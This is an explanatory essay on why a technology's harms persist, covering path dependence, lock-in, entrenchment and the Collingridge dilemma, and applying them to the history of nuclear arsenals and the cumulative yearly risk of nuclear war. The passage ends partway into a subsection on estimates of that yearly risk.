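# How the harms of a powerful new technology persist: nuclear weapons and other cases

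## What it means for a technology's harm to persist

Some technologies keep doing damage for decades or centuries after people adopt them. The United States dropped two nuclear bombs on Japan in 1945, and nine countries now hold nuclear weapons. Motorists burned leaded petrol for most of the twentieth century, and much of the lead is still in city soil. The cotton gin, a machine from the 1790s that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, made slavery in the American South more profitable. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied cases like these under names such as path dependence, lock-in and entrenchment. They all ask whether a single breakthrough can cause harm that lasts for generations.

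Showing that a technology's harm can persist requires three things beyond an old invention and a present harm. First, the harm must reach people who had no say in adopting the technology. Second, there must be an explanation of why the harm remains, whether the damage is slow to fade or somebody keeps it going. Third, the harm must be one that would not have arrived anyway by another route. The third condition is the hardest to meet because it depends on a history that never happened. If two laboratories were a year apart in reaching the same device, the winner brought the harm forward by a year, which may be a small effect compared with the harm itself.

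### Four ways a harm can last

Residue is harmful material that a technology leaves behind. Atmospheric nuclear tests put carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, into the air, where it stayed after the tests stopped. Continued use is harm that lasts because people go on using the technology, as they do with fossil fuels. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) attributes the continued use of fossil fuels to technologies and governing institutions that keep each other in place. State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in some condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals. Social after-effects are changes in institutions, wealth or attitudes that remain after the technology has gone. Economists have looked for such effects in attitudes to women's work among the descendants of farmers who used the plough.

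The term "state risk" seems to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who contrasted it with transition risk, the danger of passing from one condition to another. State risk grows with time, as the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A chance of one in a thousand each year comes to almost one in ten over a century. Transition risk does not generally build up with time, so there is no standing reason to hurry or delay the transition. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) treat the two risks separately when they examine the claim that technological progress has made a civilisation-ending catastrophe more likely.

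State risk also differs from the other three because it may never produce a victim. A country could keep an arsenal for two hundred years, never fire it, and appear in hindsight to have done no harm by keeping it. The risk counts as a harm only if we count expected damage, which is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability.

The remedies differ too. A ban on leaded petrol stops new emissions at once but doesn't remove the lead already in the ground. Dismantling every nuclear warhead would end the danger of one being fired, but harm that persists through people's attitudes has no comparable remedy. One technology may also do harm in several of these ways. Nuclear weapons, for example, have left both residue from the tests and a continuing risk from the arsenals.

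### Path dependence and lock-in

Economic history offers one set of explanations for why people keep something harmful or merely inferior. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the arrangement of letters on a typewriter as an example of an outcome that makes sense only once one knows how it came about. David calls a sequence of changes path-dependent when events far back in time, including accidents, can have an important influence on where it ends up. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out that a choice made for temporary reasons can therefore outlast them.

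Puffert (2024), in a handbook chapter also titled *Path Dependence*, lists four mechanisms that can produce this: technical interrelatedness (parts that work only with one another), investments that nobody can undo, the difficulty of getting everyone to switch together, and increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. Keyboards involve all four to some degree. A typist who has learned one layout wants machines that have it, and manufacturers build the layouts typists already know. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a well-known model in which a technology's small early lead over its competitors grows in this way.

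Some economists doubt that this leads to lasting mistakes. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis question whether economies stay with a wrong choice when everyone can discover the mistake and could correct it. If a better keyboard existed and the gains were large, somebody should be able to profit by selling it. This is a fair objection to claims about keyboards, because the person who suffers from a bad layout can buy another. The objection is much weaker when the harm falls on somebody else. For example, a driver whose exhaust poisons a stranger's child has no self-interested reason to change fuel, however good the evidence becomes.

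Lock-in is a stronger and less precise term. Loosely, it means a condition that has become very hard to leave. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which argues that advanced AI could make some institutions last for millions of years, uses a narrower definition. Under that definition, which includes human extinction, a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes that still have a real chance.

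They preferred this to an earlier definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, under which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Ord's definition needs to specify for whom change is impossible. They concede that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to make somebody's current best guess permanent from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to an argument, since both make the future predictable.

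This definition concerns prediction, not duration, so a harm can last for a century without locking in. Leaded petrol lasted about that long, but governments could ban it throughout that time, and one after another they did.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks Finnveden and colleagues' definition of "lock-in" is the best available, but he still finds the term awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he writes that it suggests a state nobody can escape, whereas in some of the central cases the people in power could change the arrangement but keep choosing not to. A government that could scrap its warheads next year, but will not, is in roughly this position. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and milder kinds of path dependence, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall in it is "significant". MacAskill therefore focuses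 on "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole life, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be.

No historical case can yet meet that second requirement, and a harm can last for generations without meeting it. But the objection MacAskill is answering, that the effects of what people do "wash out" in time, also matters on this shorter scale. History gives the objection some support, because societies have been in constant flux. MacAskill replies that past flux does not guarantee future flux, which may be right. But past flux is still evidence about past harms, so anyone who thinks a technology's harm has lasted two hundred years has to explain why it survived when so many other effects faded.

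### Degrees of resistance to change

"Hard to reverse" can describe anything from an unpopular tax to the extinction of a species. Walker's *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility* (2020) offers a finer scale to explain why established nuclear powers keep their weapons. He starts from the sociologist Paul Starr's term "entrenchment", which covers any process by which an institution, technology or group becomes resistant to pressure for change. Walker reserves the word for resistance that people can still overcome with difficulty. He calls stronger entrenchment "embeddedness", where reversal is possible in principle but extremely unlikely in practice. Permanence means reversal is impossible on any human timescale.

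Very little in social life is permanent in this sense, and Walker cites the collapse of communism as a warning to people who assume otherwise. Knowledge is the main exception. Governments can dismantle nuclear weapons but can hardly erase the knowledge that atoms can be split, so even after a harm ends, people may still know how to start it again.

A scale like this risks being circular. If the only evidence that an arrangement is embedded is that nobody has managed to end it, calling it "embedded" doesn't explain why it lasts. Walker largely avoids this problem by listing signs that an observer could look for in advance, such as a large weapons industry and acceptance by other governments, though other technologies would need their own list.

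Two further points from the same paper apply well beyond weapons. First, Starr insists that entrenchment is different from inertia, because people have to renew and reinforce an arrangement to keep it going, and they often change a good deal about it to keep the main thing the same. Investigators can look for evidence of this work in budgets, replacement programmes and lobbying. Second, Walker compares the devices that hold a policy in place to ratchets, which let a wheel turn one way but not back. Treaties and the destruction of stockpiled material can both act as ratchets, so ratchets can protect the end of a harm as well as its continuation. However, they decay if governments neglect them, and some treaties carry an expiry date.

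### How much of the harm belongs to the breakthrough

None of these terms measures anything. For that, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, break the effect of an event into factors that one can estimate separately. Take some feature of the world, here a harm. Let V be the total damage it does and T the time it lasts, given that the breakthrough happened. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the breakthrough made to each, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

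- Significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average damage per unit of time over the extra time
- Persistence = T
- Contingency = ΔT / T, the share of the time that would have been free of the harm without the breakthrough

When one multiplies the three, T and ΔT cancel, and what remains is ΔV, the damage that the breakthrough added.

Suppose a technology does 10 units of damage a year for 100 years, or 1,000 units in total. If another inventor would have built the same device 20 years later, the world would have had the harm for 80 of those years anyway. Contingency, the share of the harm's duration that depends on the breakthrough, is then 20/100, or 0.2, and the effect of the breakthrough is 10 × 100 × 0.2 = 200 units. The other 800 units are also real damage, but they would have happened without this breakthrough.

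Significance has to be averaged over only the extra time an event adds, which matters when a harm grows. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It would have been present in the middle two periods regardless, so the event is responsible for the first and last, which total 1 + 8 = 9 units. Multiplying significance (9/2), persistence (4) and contingency (1/2) gives the same total. Using the average over all four periods (15/4) as the significance would give 7.5, which is too low because the worst period was one of those the event added.

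The basic version fails when a breakthrough makes a harm worse without making it last longer. Suppose a harm would have run for 100 years at 5 units a year, and an invention raised it to 10 units a year. The invention adds no extra time, so calculating significance means dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues sketch an alternative that avoids this problem, in which significance is V/T, the average harm per year, and contingency is ΔV/V, the share of the harm that depends on the event. In this example, that gives 10 × 100 × 0.5 = 500 units of added harm. The cotton gin case may require this version, at least in part, because slavery in North America was already well over a century old when the machine appeared.

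Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which also makes the estimate uncertain. If historians are evenly split on whether a second inventor would have arrived after 20 years or never, the expected extra time is 60 years (halfway between 20 and 100), contingency is 0.6, and the expected effect is 600 units. The answer to this one disputed question can move the result anywhere from 200 to 1,000 units. MacAskill and colleagues also warn against averaging each factor separately and then multiplying, because the result usually differs from the average of the product.

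They present this as an aid to thinking, and it would be unreasonable to expect precise figures from it for something like slavery. It helps separate two claims that people often confuse: that a harm was terrible and lasting, and that a particular invention caused it. It also deals with only one feature of the world at a time, so a technology's benefits need a separate estimate, and a large figure for one harm isn't enough to judge the whole technology.

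### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies, explained why it is hard to stop a technology's lasting harms early. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge added that by the time the need is plain, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and people lack the power to change it quickly or cheaply.

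Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma but few read the rest of Collingridge's work. He thought that several things besides entrenchment make a technology hard to correct. Competition can narrow the options, for example when rivals all improve the same design and nobody explores another. Experts with a stake in a technology can shield it from criticism. Large scale is also an obstacle, because big, costly installations that take years to build and need specialised infrastructure may be cheap to run, but they make mistakes very slow to fix. Since nobody can foresee every harm, he advised societies to favour technologies that they can correct cheaply, keep several options open, and prefer many small units to a few huge ones, even at some loss of efficiency.

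Genus and Stirling point out a gap in that advice. Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them beforehand or give them real influence against powerful interests. The gap is wider for harms that last for generations, because many of the people affected are not yet alive.

The dilemma also fits some technologies better than others. It assumes that early ignorance is the obstacle, but ignorance was not the obstacle with nuclear weapons, because destruction was their purpose and the whole world saw the result in August 1945. In other cases, people were partly responsible for the ignorance. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s a single leading authority on environmental lead, Kehoe, came to determine what counted as safe exposure, and the threshold was wrong. More independent researchers might have found the harm sooner.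 How "expensive, difficult and slow" change becomes also varies, so a government can expect resistance but can't tell from the dilemma how much.

### Questions to put to each case

How to respond to a technology's persistent harm depends on whether the harm comes from a residue, which can be cleaned up or waited out, or from continued use, which calls for a substitute or a ban. A case that involves both may need both kinds of response.

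A technology's harm might persist because of chemistry, sunk investment, fear of a rival, law or habit. It helps to ask what would happen if everyone stopped maintaining what sustains it. Some harms would end within a year, while others would continue almost unchanged.

A technology's harm is likely to last when the people who could stop it benefit from the technology and the harm falls on others, especially people who are poor, far away or not yet born. But the two groups can overlap. Car drivers, for example, breathe the same polluted air as everyone else.

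If a harm has ended, we need to establish what ended it, how long that took after the evidence was clear, what the replacement cost, and whether anything now prevents the harm from returning. If it has not ended, the most similar case in which the harm did end is the best guide to what could end it.

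## Nuclear weapons: how the arsenals became hard to give up

The United States built the first nuclear weapons in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, which began in October 1941 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Japan surrendered a month later, but the programme continued after the war. The Soviet Union sped up its own bomb project after Hiroshima, Britain restarted one it had paused during the fighting, and other countries followed. For a short period in 1946, when very few bombs existed, governments discussed giving the weapon up.

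### Disagreement about the danger

Scientists were warning of an arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe describe how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the problem with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, warned President Harry Truman that an uncontrolled arms race would probably end in a "disaster of civilization", according to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), a history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. By the end of 1945, groups of scientists were campaigning for "international control of atomic energy". They wanted a treaty or an international body to regulate the weapons and the science and materials behind them. Some people called for a world government.

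The two leaders whose agreement mattered most were not convinced. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, describes Truman as only half persuaded and suggests that Stalin never considered international control. In international relations, "macrosecuritisation" means persuading people that something threatens all of humanity and calls for extraordinary measures. In 1945 people disagreed on both points. By the time most of them recognised the danger, governments and armed forces had organised themselves around the bomb, and removing it was difficult and expensive. The article therefore treats nuclear weapons as a case of the Collingridge dilemma.

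The whole world had just seen the bomb's effects, but someone could accept that one bomb destroys a city and still doubt that a world with such bombs would eventually destroy itself. The hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile were still years away. The scientists were worried about arsenals that did not yet exist, and a politician could reasonably wonder whether they would ever be built.

It is harder to show that the disagreement was decisive. Truman and Stalin might have fully agreed about the danger and still not trusted each other to disarm. The one serious attempt at international control suggests that mistrust would have been a large obstacle even if they had agreed.

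### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, to design a system for controlling nuclear energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, wrote most of the committee's report. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published that March, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world. The authority would also oversee nuclear research and production, inspect for secret weapons work, and license countries to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

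The plan concentrated on uranium because people thought the ore was rare, and nobody can make a bomb without it, however much they know. Oppenheimer also wanted the authority itself to do advanced research, because he thought inspectors who only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat. The plan relied more on openness than on punishment, and by the end of it the United States would have given up its bombs and shared what it knew.

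Truman would not give up the bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised earlier presidents, to present the proposal to the United Nations. As Summerscales recounts, Baruch added compulsory inspections and sanctions for violators, and removed the right of the Security Council's permanent members to veto them. The United States would start destroying its weapons only after the system was in operation. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

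The Soviet Union answered within days with the Gromyko Plan, which reversed the order so that every country would disarm before international control began.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had several. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly making some. The Soviet Union was in fact doing so, with the help of information that spies had taken from Los Alamos. The veto also mattered to Soviet leaders, because they believed that the Security Council already favoured the West. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, cites the Soviet refusal to accept strict monitoring as an early example of a general difficulty, and adds that arms control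 rarely happens when it would limit the power of the powerful.

By mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in the scheme, and by the end of the year the negotiations had failed. Some bargaining continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, according to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Support in Washington for international control was also shallow, and some of it was cynical. Oppenheimer later described the Baruch Plan as a negotiating position that could never have been the basis of an agreement. He blamed the Soviet government for much of the failure, but also criticised his own for never approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level.

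This fits poorly with the Collingridge reading. If so many things stood in the way, controlling the bomb in 1946 was hard, even though it was early. It was easy only technically, because there were few warheads to dismantle and few known mines to supervise. Still, the country with a monopoly on the weapon seriously discussed giving it up, which no nuclear government has done more than briefly since. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Stalin might have bargained differently if he had taken the danger more seriously.

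### The build-up

From 1949 two rivals had the bomb, so arguing for international control meant arguing that both should disarm together. That year Oppenheimer and the other members of an official advisory committee opposed building the hydrogen bomb because they thought it unnecessary and morally wrong, but the government built it anyway.

The idea of controlling the raw material failed because prospectors had found by the 1950s that uranium was far more common than anyone had thought, so no authority could hope to own all of it. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to make weapons. The proposal led to the creation in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. Summerscales counts France, India and Pakistan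 among the countries that received peaceful help and later used it to develop weapons.

The American and Soviet arsenals grew to tens of thousands of warheads between the early 1950s and the mid-1980s. Leaders in both countries believed that nuclear weapons made a major war less likely, and the *European Journal of International Relations* article treats this belief as central to why the weapons stayed. The article argues that relying on them is a bad trade-off in the long run, because a war that does come will be far worse and later generations bear much of that risk. But a government that expects to be in office for only a few years may find the trade-off attractive.

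Diplomats gradually turned to the more modest goal of stopping more countries from getting the bomb. Their effort began with an Irish resolution at the UN in 1961 and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. Walker thinks the wording ensured the promise would have no force. The treaty also gave the five countries' arsenals a legal standing they had not had before.

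### Walker's six marks of embeddedness

Walker explains why established nuclear powers do not disarm by describing six changes that happen inside a country when it moves from developing a bomb to deploying one.

The first is the growth of what he calls estates. The production estate is the factories and laboratories that make warheads and their materials, and the operational estate is the bases, launch sites and chains of command that would use them. The United States is now replacing almost all of both. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that the new US land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. Before approving the programme, the government dismissed alternatives that looked workable and much cheaper. The delay will keep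 the old Minuteman missiles in service until at least 2050.

The second change is military activation, in which armed forces write nuclear weapons into their plans, train to use them and arrange their other forces around them. Britain, for instance, said in 2025 that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft to join NATO's arrangements for sharing nuclear weapons. The Royal Air Force will have a nuclear role from the early 2030s, its first since 1998.

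Nuclear weapons can also create a security dilemma, in which a country arms to protect itself, its rival arms in response, and both may end up less safe. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and began to deploy them. Walker thinks the decision had more to do with national pride and party politics than with defence, and that the Indian military did not welcome it. Pakistan responded with its own arsenal, which arguably left India worse off. Once both countries were armed, each had a much better reason to keep its weapons than it originally had to build them.

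Fourth, the weapons become part of a country's identity. Crowds celebrated the 1998 tests in both India and Pakistan. In France, support for the arsenal extends across the political parties, and a participant at the workshop behind Walker's paper said France would never give it up. Possession also changes how leaders see themselves. British prime ministers, for example, write private letters on their first day in office telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack has wiped out the government.

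Walker's fifth mark is the story governments need to justify all this. French politicians often say that the national deterrent guarantees that nobody will ever invade France again. British governments prefer to describe theirs as insurance against an uncertain future. That is a poor comparison, because the weapons could not compensate anyone after a nuclear war, and owning them adds to the danger. Governments also have to explain why a weapon that keeps their own country safe would be so dangerous in anyone else's hands. One answer has been to promise to disarm eventually.

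The last step is international recognition, when other governments, above all the great powers, stop trying to reverse a country's nuclear status and accept it. The United States accepted Israel's arsenal informally under Richard Nixon and India's formally under George W. Bush. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only North Korea lacks this recognition.

These six may not all be causes. Recognition in particular may be mostly a result, because governments tend to accept an arsenal once they conclude that they can't remove it. North Korea offers a partial test, because its arsenal is less widely accepted than Pakistan's. If acceptance helps make an arsenal permanent, North Korea should be easier to disarm. Few people would expect that, although other governments could at least offer to lift sanctions in return.

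### Inside the state or between states

The usual explanation for nuclear weapons is rivalry between states. No world government protects them from each other, so a country that fears a nuclear-armed enemy wants a bomb too. Kenneth Waltz, one of the best-known defenders of this view, thought the result was good because fear of the weapons made governments cautious. Others who also start from rivalry think it leaves humanity in permanent danger.

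Walker accepts that rivalry matters but claims that forces inside states matter at least as much, and generally more. He points out that most countries live in the same dangerous world and have chosen to do without nuclear weapons. France and Britain are only marginally involved in nuclear conflicts, yet they are among the most attached to their arsenals. When the British government began its campaign to replace the Trident submarine force in 2006, it took for granted that Britain should remain a nuclear power and concentrated on getting the decision through Parliament. In Walker's view, the main motives were great-power status, the relationship with the United States, and the difficulty of closing such a large enterprise.

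Secrecy helps keep such decisions within a small group. Walker doubts that many nuclear governments have ever fully examined the case for and against keeping the weapons. Public pressure is usually weak. Large protests have come mainly during acute crises, and campaigners found it harder to keep people's attention after governments stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere. Voters have sometimes responded more warmly to promises of a larger arsenal, as in the US elections of 1960 and 1980.

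The end of the Cold War was something like a natural experiment, because rivalry between Washington and Moscow fell sharply around 1990. If rivalry were the only reason to keep the arsenals, one or both governments might have been expected to think seriously about abolition. They made deep cuts, but neither came close to disarming, and Britain and France kept their weapons too. This fits Walker's account fairly well. A defender of the rivalry explanation can reply that governments kept their weapons in case hostility returned. It did return, and ten or fifteen quiet years may have been too short to test the explanation.

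Walker's claim seems strongest for Britain and France, and weakest for Pakistan, which has fought several wars with a much larger neighbour that also has nuclear weapons. The choice of explanation has practical consequences. The US government argued in 2018 that nuclear disarmament would have to wait until every country felt secure without the weapons. Walker objects that this puts all the blame on the international situation. A government that accepts the US argument has no need to examine its own budgets, contractors and habits.

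### Countries that stopped or disarmed

Walker maintains that no "fully-fledged" nuclear state has ever given up its weapons. Some participants at the workshop raised the obvious counterexample, South Africa. By the usual count it had six finished bombs and parts of a seventh (Walker says seven warheads) when F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them around 1990. Walker answers that South Africa had not turned its warheads into usable military weapons and did not show the six marks, so its programme was entrenched but not embedded.

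That answer may just define the exception away, but it has some independent support. The programme was secret, and South Africans learned of the bombs only in 1993, after they were gone. The arsenal therefore lacked the public knowledge that national pride, a public justification and foreign recognition all depend on. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Israel has never openly declared its arsenal and has kept it for decades. White-minority rule and the Cold War fighting in the region were also ending at the same time, so the case doesn't settle whether internal or external forces matter more.

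Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had thousands of Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. All three had sent them to Russia by the end of 1996. They had never had full control of the weapons, although they are often described as countries that gave up the bomb. Walker notes that the most important nuclear facilities and the decision-making machinery were in Russia, which helped Russia inherit the Soviet Union's nuclear status. The other three had missiles and bases but no command or nuclear doctrine of their own.

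Ukraine's experience may discourage other states from disarming. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine assurances about its security in return for its disarmament, and Russia later invaded. Belarus has moved away from disarmament, though it has no nuclear weapons of its own. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia is building facilities there for Russian nuclear weapons.

Many more countries stopped before they had a bomb. In the 1960s and 1970s, diplomats worried most about six "threshold" states: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Argentina and Brazil never built a weapon, South Africa built some and dismantled them, and the other three are still armed. Sweden and Switzerland also abandoned weapons programmes. In both countries, some of the people involved resisted the decision, which suggests that a programme gains defenders well before it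 produces a weapon.

The countries that crossed the threshold were probably also the ones that wanted the bomb most, so they might have kept it even without large nuclear estates and national myths. Sweden, for example, had doubts about the project it gave up, and Pakistan did not share them. This makes it hard to tell whether crossing the threshold itself makes a country keep its weapons. Separating the two explanations would require a country that became fully armed and then lost its original motive. Britain, which still has its nuclear-armed submarines, may come closest.

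Walker suggests that even Britain might have to give up its arsenal if Scotland became independent. The submarine bases are in Scotland, whose largest party wants both independence and the removal of the weapons, and the rest of the country has no plausible alternative site. In 2021, however, the British government raised the upper limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260.

### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

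The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be uninvented, which people who think disarmament is futile often deny. They argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends heavily on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and pass on in person because they can't write all of it down. Soviet and British scientists both started with a great deal of information about the American plutonium bomb, the Soviets from spies and the British from colleagues who had worked at Los Alamos, but both countries still took years to reproduce it. If design work stopped, and the last experienced designers died without training anyone, a country that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it.

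The historical evidence is suggestive, but the Soviet and British delays reflect more than missing know-how, because much of the effort went into producing plutonium. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, those in a later programme would know from the start that a bomb is possible. They would also have far better computers and decades more published physics.

Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, argues that it doesn't matter whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented. People normally give up old technologies when they no longer see a use for them, and the knowledge survives harmlessly in books. The treaties against chemical and biological weapons give this some support. Trager thinks governments found those bans easier to accept because some powerful countries considered the weapons less effective than others they had, and could worry less about cheating.

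Nuclear governments, however, think they use their weapons every day as a threat, so they do not regard them as useless. Wilson's argument would apply only after governments had changed their minds about deterrence, and the habits and institutions that Walker describes make that unlikely.

Even if they did change their minds, rearmament would still be possible, and a crisis could start a race to rebuild in which the first country to finish had a monopoly. Because the knowledge of how to make the weapons is permanent, Walker concludes that a disarmed world would need supervision for a very long time. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed using that knowledge for "weaponless deterrence", in which countries would have no bombs but would keep the ability to make them, so that nobody would gain much by cheating. Walker asks which countries would be allowed to keep that ability, what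 they would keep, and who would check. He is not confident that anyone has good answers.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because everyone involved can agree that rearmament would be possible and would take time. The important questions are how long it would take and whether other countries would notice. Losing tacit knowledge and destroying plutonium and enriched uranium would both lengthen the delay. In 1946 inspectors would have had to visit every site, but satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling now reveal a good deal of nuclear activity from a distance. Because the knowledge is permanent, disarmament would probably need constant upkeep, but this does not show that disarmament is impossible.

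### Fewer warheads, more owners

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, by the usual estimate, and about 12,187 in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda. This fall of more than 80% reduced the damage that a full-scale war could do, but more countries have the weapons now than in 1986. India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the list since then, and South Africa is the only country to have left it.

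The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones, and they seem to be doing so more slowly each year. New warheads may soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. Of the 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired. The stockpiles held roughly 130 more warheads than a year earlier, although part of that increase comes from better information about Russia. All nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising their arsenals, and between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

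China's build-up is the largest change. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year before, and more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Ozimek (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. It would still have far fewer than either Russia or the United States, which together own about 86% of all warheads.

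New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. It had capped the number of strategic weapons each side could deploy and required both sides to declare how many they had. Kristensen and Korda point out that outsiders have now lost that source of data. The treaty did little to lock in restraint, because its limits lapsed on schedule while the missile and submarine programmes have budgets that run for decades.

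On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Their agreement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of the weapons.

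Trump, Xi and Putin set no timetable and announced no treaty negotiations. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller than the others, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin acknowledged that the declaration's goals were not ambitious. Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, but his government continues to build more. At the start of the meeting, Trump said of the weapons, "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up."

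The sentence about nuclear war comes from a joint statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in Geneva in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with helping to prepare the way for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole category of missiles and a 1991 treaty that made large cuts in long-range weapons. A declaration without a timetable can therefore help bring about arms cuts. In October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and discussed eliminating nuclear weapons altogether, but the talks broke down over American plans for missile defence. Walker calls that conversation the one fleeting occasion when leaders of nuclear-armed states seriously considered giving up their nuclear weapons.

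## Nuclear weapons: the risk handed to each generation

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Nuclear testing has hurt people since then, but the worst harm the arsenals could do has not happened. Nuclear war is a state risk, meaning that every year the weapons exist brings another chance of it. The expected harm depends on how likely a war is and how bad it would be, and experts disagree about both.

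### How a small yearly chance adds up

Let p be the chance of nuclear war in any one year. Suppose for now that p never changes and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one war in n years is therefore:

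1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance of a century without war is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of war is about 63%. If p is 0.1%, the chance of war is about 10% over a century and 63% over a millennium. As long as p stays constant and above zero, the chance of war approaches 100% over time.

Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, concludes from this that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing is done. He compares it to murder in a city that has ten murders a year. The murders are human choices that the police can influence, but we can still be confident that someone will be murdered in the next decade unless something changes drastically.

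In reality, p changes from year to year. The chance of getting through a period without war is then the product of each year's (1 − p). A single bad year can matter a great deal, since one year with a 20% chance of war adds about as much risk as 22 years at 1%.

If p falls fast enough, the total chance of war stays below 100%. For example, if p starts at 1% and shrinks by a fiftieth of its value every year, the chance that war ever comes is only about 39%. A slower fall may not be enough. If p is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on, the chance of war is about 50% after a century and 91% after a thousand years, and it still approaches 100%.

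So humanity could keep some nuclear risk indefinitely and still have a good chance of avoiding nuclear war, provided the risk shrinks quickly. Rendall thinks this is difficult but possible. War between Western European countries was once routine and is now hard to imagine, and he sees no law of nature that would prevent the same change elsewhere. The political scientist Joseph Nye similarly wrote in 1986 that over eight thousand years, humanity may well have concerns other than nuclear war and will probably have colonies in space.

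### Estimates of the yearly chance

Leaders act on some view of this risk even if they never put a number on it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. In that account, hawks favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves favoured whatever kept that risk lowest, even if it was less likely to work.

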